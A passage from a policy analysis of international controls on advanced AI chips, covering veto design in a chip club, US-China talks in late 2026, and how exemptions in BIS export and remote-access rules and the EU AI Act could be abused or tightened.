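A chip club would have a similar advantage at the start. The United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands could together withhold advanced chips, memory and manufacturing equipment from any country that refused certification. No group without Taiwan could do so nearly as well. The club might have to defend this ban at the WTO, which gave the Kimberley Process a waiver for its trade restrictions in 2003. Without a similar waiver, the club would probably rely on the national security exception.

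The comparison with the Montreal Protocol does not hold for China, because the Protocol threatened countries with losing a trade they still had, whereas US export controls already deny China many of the chips a club could withhold. The club would therefore need something like Belfield's offer of restored access, and Washington would have to honour it. The offer would also be worth less each year as China built up its own supply chain.

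### The case for a veto

The great powers insisted on a veto in the UN Security Council in 1945, and there would probably have been no United Nations without it. A limit on training has the same problem, because it would mean little without the United States and China, and neither is likely to let a majority of other governments decide how large a model it may train or who may inspect its military data centres. A majority that outvoted either country could not make it comply, and that country might leave.

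Consensus can also make rules more widely acceptable, because a list that a rival has agreed to is harder to dismiss as a trade weapon. SIPRI stresses that the export-control regimes' lists apply to all destinations, rest on shared security reasons, and are used by many non-members. It takes the regimes' survival, and the little support for proposals to replace them, as evidence that members still value the regimes.

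But major powers do sometimes join treaties that give them no general veto. The United States, Russia and China all belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol. In 1995 Russia objected to a decision on its failure to stop making ozone-destroying chemicals, but the Montreal parties adopted it anyway. The decision restricted Russian exports but also supported foreign funding to close the factories. Russia stayed in the protocol and ended production in 2000.

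These powers kept some protection for themselves. A single negative vote can defeat an amendment to the basic obligations of the Chemical Weapons Convention. American law also lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, which in effect gives the United States a veto over the convention's most intrusive measure. Few weapons programmes or factories making ozone-depleting chemicals were as valuable to their owners as frontier AI is now, so Washington and Beijing may accept less than the two treaties suggest.

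A workable compromise might limit the veto to a few decisions and a few governments. Changing the basic obligation, such as the ban on large runs, could require American and Chinese consent plus a two-thirds majority. Technical updates within agreed bounds could be automatic, and inspections could proceed unless three-quarters of the members objected. In the earlier example, giving only two members a veto would block about 4% of proposals, compared with 57% if all 42 had one. The other 40 would have to accept an openly unequal arrangement, as most NPT members do. If China or the United States were accused, the scheme could still request an inspection, but it could not force that government to let inspectors in.

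### Where governments stand in late 2026

The United States and China are talking about AI, but the announced subjects do not include certifying chips or limiting training. After their September summit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, which would next meet by November, and a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify. The channel was still not operational by mid-November, according to VOA (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent planned to discuss safety warnings and ways of testing advanced systems at talks in Shenzhen that month.

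After the Shenzhen talks, Bessent said Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this. Trump also repeated his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which leaves little room for an international agency with majority voting.

The United States has been building its own group. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the State Department announced the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. Its ten signatories are the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. They promise to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology and to protect the infrastructure that AI supply chains depend on.

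The declaration could be the start of a chip club, since it brings together the leading chip designers, the main memory makers and several large importers. But Taiwan, home to TSMC, and the Netherlands, home to ASML, are not signatories. The declaration also has no reported system for certifying members or refusing trade to outsiders. China's foreign ministry responded that AI should benefit all humanity and that it opposed "closed, exclusive groupings".

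China is friendlier toward the older regimes. SIPRI notes that a Chinese white paper in late 2025 highlighted the country's work in the NSG and its contacts with the other three regimes. SIPRI suggests that members review China's pending applications. The United States has meanwhile reduced its involvement. In March 2025 the Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings.

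The latest test of consensus on military AI went badly. In November 2026, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva under pressure to start negotiating binding rules on autonomous weapons. Russia held up the opening in a dispute over observers' rights (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026). Five days later it rejected the word "negotiate" in the final report. The members settled for a promise to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose content and legal status they left open. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, blames both Russia and the United States, so excluding a single objector might not have been enough.

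## Deciding what to exempt

Whoever writes the rules for a chip scheme also has to decide whom to exempt. Without exemptions, a university with one server of eight H100s would face the same paperwork as the owner of the imagined data centre. If all the AI computing capacity sold by the end of 2025 were in servers of that size, officials would have to track about 2.5 million of them. Some governments would also refuse to join a scheme that covered their military computers.

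Exemptions can depend on the quantity of chips, the type of chip, the user or the use, and US export rules have used all four since 2024. But cheats can pretend to qualify for any exemption. A large buyer can divide its order into small ones, and a company that trains language models can claim that it uses its chips only to recommend videos.

### Small orders

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to send advanced AI chips almost anywhere in the world. One exception, for small orders, let a buyer receive chips with a combined TPP of up to 26.9 million per calendar year, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). That is about 1,700 H100s. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026, so there is no record of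 how much smuggling the exception would have allowed.

The allowance had two obvious weaknesses. It restarted every January, so a buyer could have bought 1,700 H100s in December and another 1,700 a few weeks later. It also applied to each buyer separately, so six shell companies could together have bought the 10,000 H100s in the imagined data centre within a year.

Tao Burga's proposal for "High Security" chips would cut the allowance for uncertified chips going to less trusted countries to 200 H100-equivalents a year. A smuggler would then need 50 shell companies instead of six. At $5,000 each, they would cost $250,000, very little compared with at least $100 million for the chips. The smaller allowance would help mainly by giving investigators more companies to notice. If each company had an independent 5% chance of exposure, the chance of catching at least one would rise from 26% to 92%.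 The change would also burden honest buyers, since a university that wanted 300 uncertified chips would need a licence.

A draft US rule of March 2026 would have eased the requirements for small orders if the manufacturer monitored the chips and prevented buyers from clustering them (connecting them into one large machine). That would have addressed the main reason for collecting many small orders, although chips that cannot be clustered can still do separate jobs. Law firms' summaries of the rule that BIS issued eight months later describe no such exception, and that rule's main new control allows no licence exceptions unless BIS decides otherwise.

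### Rented chips

For years, a Chinese company that could not legally buy an H100 could rent one abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that US export controls did not cover computing power provided as a service, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, extends those controls to the largest of these rentals.

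A supplier now needs a licence to send AI chips to a data centre outside the United States if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to restricted companies. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in one of more than 20 countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia. BIS decides each application on its merits.

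The limit is equivalent to 758 H100s or 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). It applies only to the computing power that restricted companies can use, so the owner of the imagined data centre could rent 757 of its 10,000 H100s to a Chinese company without triggering it. Those chips would need just over a year to reach 10²⁵ FLOP.

BIS adds up the computing power across "linked data centers", so dividing the chips between connected buildings does not lower the total. Linked data centers are sites whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data "as a unified whole", and the link can be digital or physical. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that it is less clear whether BIS also combines the computing power of separate customers. If two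 unrelated Chinese companies each rented 500 H100s in the same building, they would have 7.9 million TPP each and 15.8 million together.

The rule continues to apply after delivery. If a data centre buys chips for local customers and later rents too many of them to a restricted company, BIS treats the change as a transfer that needs a licence, even if the present owner had no part in the original export. Operators who were already providing a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, and applying by then is not enough. BIS did not define "significant volume", but according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), it is reasonable to expect the phrase to include anything above 12 million TPP.

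BIS also narrowed an older exemption. US export controls normally don't apply to a foreign-made product that contains only a small share of American parts, but a company can no longer rely on this for servers containing controlled chips if it knows of a prohibited use.

All of this depends on knowing who the customers are. A supplier has to find out how the data centre screens them, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. This default is sensible because a supplier would otherwise benefit from not asking.

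Screening the direct customer may not be enough. BIS says the control also covers a customer elsewhere that trains models for a restricted company or supplies models to one. A data centre operator in Malaysia might rent 1,000 H100s to a Singaporean start-up without knowing who the start-up's clients are. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects operators to need new contracts that require customers to disclose their clients.

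The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it power over remote access, but that Congress has not passed the bill. If a court decided that BIS lacked this power, renting would again be largely exempt, whatever limit BIS had chosen.

### Ten sites with 700 chips each

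A simple way to test any quantity limit is to work out how much someone could get by repeatedly staying just below it. Suppose a Chinese company rents 700 H100s at each of ten data centres run by unconnected operators. Each site provides about 11.1 million TPP, which is under the limit. In total, the company has 7,000 chips and about 111 million TPP, more than nine times the limit.

Unlinked sites cannot efficiently train one large model together, but they can train ten smaller models, try out ten designs or generate synthetic data. The company could still train one model across the sites over the internet at half the usual speed, reaching 10²⁵ FLOP in about 83 days. BIS could then argue that the sites were linked, but each operator would see only its own customer's traffic.

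An older control might apply instead. Since 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips "for" a company based in a restricted country. According to Holland & Knight, BIS said in November that this had always included chips for a data centre where such a company uses more than 50% of the computing power, and it told violators to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable. If BIS's interpretation holds, the company would exceed the 50% limit at any site where it was the only customer. It could stay within the limit by renting 700 chips at sites with at least 1,400 H100s each.

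The same test can be applied to the other limits. In this table, the last two columns show how many separate units a cheat would need to get 10,000 H100s, and whether ten sites of 700 would be exempt:

| Limit | What it counts | Largest exempt amount | Units for 10,000 H100s | Ten sites exempt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 rule | Chips rented to restricted companies at one site or linked sites | 757 H100s | 14 | Yes, if unlinked and not mainly for restricted companies |
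| AI Diffusion Rule | One buyer's orders in a calendar year | About 1,700 H100s | 6 | Yes with ten buyers, no with one |
| Burga's limit for uncertified chips | One buyer's orders in a year | 200 H100-equivalents | 50 | No |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Chips in one cluster | 16 H100-equivalents | 625 | No |

A lower limit makes splitting harder, but it also covers many more honest users. Adding up everything one company owns or rents would catch the ten sites without lowering the limit.

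### American companies

The November rule also requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. A recipient is exempt if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. Sending 1,000 H100s to a local cloud company in Malaysia would therefore require a licence, but sending them to an American competitor there would not.

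In return, the exporter must report to BIS by the first business day of the following month. National Law Review lists what the report contains: the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. These reports could give a chip registry many of its entries for the five countries, but the list does not include serial numbers. An inspector could learn from the reports that a building should hold 1,000 H100s, but not whether the 1,000 in its racks were the same ones.

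An exemption for a whole category of users is also easier to abuse than one for named companies. A smuggler might set up a parent company in the United States, although BIS would at least have its name. For the United Arab Emirates, BIS exempted only transactions in which all the parties are on an approved list.

American ownership does not exempt a data centre from the remote-access limit. If an American company imported 1,000 H100s into Malaysia without a licence, it would still need one to rent them all to a Chinese company. The location of the chips matters more than who owns them. National Law Review notes that the remote-access control does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have never been exported. This control would therefore not stop the Chinese company from renting all 7,000 chips in Virginia. American officials could inspect that building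 much more easily, but BIS would not receive a licence application to prompt an inspection.

### Recommender systems

Online shops and social networks use AI chips to run systems that choose which products or videos to show each customer. BIS regards these "commercial recommender systems" as less of a security threat, so a restricted company can rent any amount of computing power for them if the supplier files a report. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest existing products, services or content. A system that generates text, images, audio, video or software does not qualify.

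Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the supplier must report the customer, the TPP provided and the checks it has carried out. Katten also found that the rule exempts recommender systems, but one passage in its introduction says operators serving them need a licence after 90 days. A company planning to use the exemption would be wise to ask BIS which it meant.

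The larger problem is that the same H100 can switch from recommending videos to training a language model within a day. A large social network could plausibly rent 10,000 of them for recommendations, and the supplier would be unlikely to notice if their use changed. The power and telemetry tests described earlier can often distinguish training from other work, but recommender systems also need training, so detecting training would not prove a violation. An inspector would need to see the code, or at least a reliable record of it.

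This exemption is therefore much riskier than one based on a fixed number of chips. BIS might reduce the risk by capping each company's exemption at the computing power its recommender systems plausibly need, which would limit how much a false claim could exempt. But BIS would then have to estimate the needs of companies it cannot easily inspect, and a company with a fast-growing shopping app might legitimately outgrow its cap.

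### Chips that are not meant for data centres

Exempting a type of chip is simpler, because the exporter can classify it before shipping. Mondaq's *China Semiconductor Export Regulations, Episode V* (2024) describes how BIS split an existing licence exception in two in 2024 for certain chips that are not used in data centres and stay within a performance limit. The version for restricted countries such as China required the exporter to notify BIS and wait 25 days for confirmation. The version for many other destinations required no notice. Both required a written purchase order.

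These exceptions keep controls on AI chips from blocking sales of ordinary products such as gaming graphics cards. But a buyer can still put the exempt chips in a data centre, though it takes more than three of the most powerful ones to replace each H100. An order for 30,000 graphics cards from a firm with no shops would be an obvious warning sign, but only if someone looked at the purchase orders together.

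### Research, open source and the military in the EU

The EU AI Act exempts developers according to what they do with a model or how they release it, rather than how many chips they use.

The research exclusion covers AI systems and models developed and put into service only for scientific research and development. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. A university can therefore train an experimental model without preparing the documents that a commercial provider needs. If it later releases the model commercially, the normal duties apply.

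A company could misuse this exclusion by training a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, describing it as research and keeping it for its own staff. The Act's introduction leaves less room for this, because it says the duties should always apply to models with systemic risk, even though they should not normally apply to models used only for a company's internal processes. That passage guides interpretation but is not binding, so a court might have to decide how far it applies.

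Open-source models are partly exempt. If a provider lets anyone use, change and share a model, and publishes the model's parameters and information about its design and use, it does not have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model. It still has to follow EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

None of this relief applies to a model with systemic risk, so the provider of an open model as large as Llama 3.1 405B would have the same duties as the provider of a closed one. That makes sense, because nobody can recall the parameters once the public has copied them.

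The Act's broadest exclusion covers AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a private company makes them. If an army gives such a system to the police for ordinary law enforcement, the Act applies to that use. A company that sells a general-purpose model to both banks and armies also keeps its normal duties for the model.

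A military exemption is acceptable in a product safety law, since governments answer for their armed forces in other ways. It would not work in a treaty that limited training, because a government that wanted to evade the treaty would put the chips in a military building.

Nuclear safeguards offer a compromise. A country that has promised not to build nuclear weapons may withdraw material from inspection for certain military uses, such as submarine reactors. It must still tell the IAEA how much it has withdrawn, and inspections resume when the material returns to peaceful use. Similarly, a government could keep inspectors out of a military data centre but declare that it held 10,000 H100s. The other members would not know what the chips were computing, but they could subtract the chips from the ledger and calculate the largest model those chips could train.

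### Making exemptions harder to abuse

The ten-site example shows why a limit should apply to each ultimate owner, across everything it buys or rents. California's SB 53 already does this with revenue, combining a developer's revenue with its affiliates' before applying its limit. For rented chips, only a regulator could add up the total, because each of the ten operators could honestly report 700 H100s without knowing about the other nine.

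Tracing ownership is slow and exposes commercial secrets. It can also be unfair to honest companies, because two subsidiaries with the same distant parent would have to share one allowance even if they never work together.

BIS can add up a company's chips only if someone reports the exempt ones too. The November rule requires reports for recommender systems and for American companies in the five countries, but the law firms describe no routine report for rentals below 12 million TPP. If BIS required one for every rental above 100 H100s to a restricted company, it would see the 7,000 chips in the ten operators' reports. To avoid being reported, the company would have to split the chips across at least 70 sites. Operators would have more paperwork, and BIS, which is already short of staff, would have more to read. Reports it didn't read would be of little use. A dishonest operator could also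 lie, but prosecutors could then use the false statement against it.

Exemptions should expire. India's nuclear waiver shows how hard it is to withdraw one that has no end date. A fixed computing allowance also becomes more generous as algorithms improve. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, 757 H100s will be able to do in November 2028 what would have taken about 6,000 in November 2026. With an expiry date, officials would have to justify keeping the same allowance.

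The drawback is that lenders may hesitate to finance a data centre, which takes years to pay for itself, if its main customer's exemption could end in two years. Officials can reduce this uncertainty by announcing the review date and criteria in advance, but regular reviews also give companies repeated chances to lobby for a larger allowance.

Larger allowances should come with stronger security. The AI Diffusion Rule did this for its most trusted data-centre operators, which could build in many countries under a single authorisation. They had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also required them to give 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries or building in a new country. BIS abolished this programme along with the rest of the rule. Burga's proposal applies the same principle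 to the chip itself.

This gives companies a reason to pay for location checks and tamper resistance before the law requires them. But large companies can afford the audits more easily than small ones, and older chips may not qualify at all. Nvidia's tracking tool, for example, does not support cryptographic attestation for the H100. The owner of the imagined data centre might have to replace all 10,000 chips to get the larger allowance, and would then have to find a new owner for the old ones.
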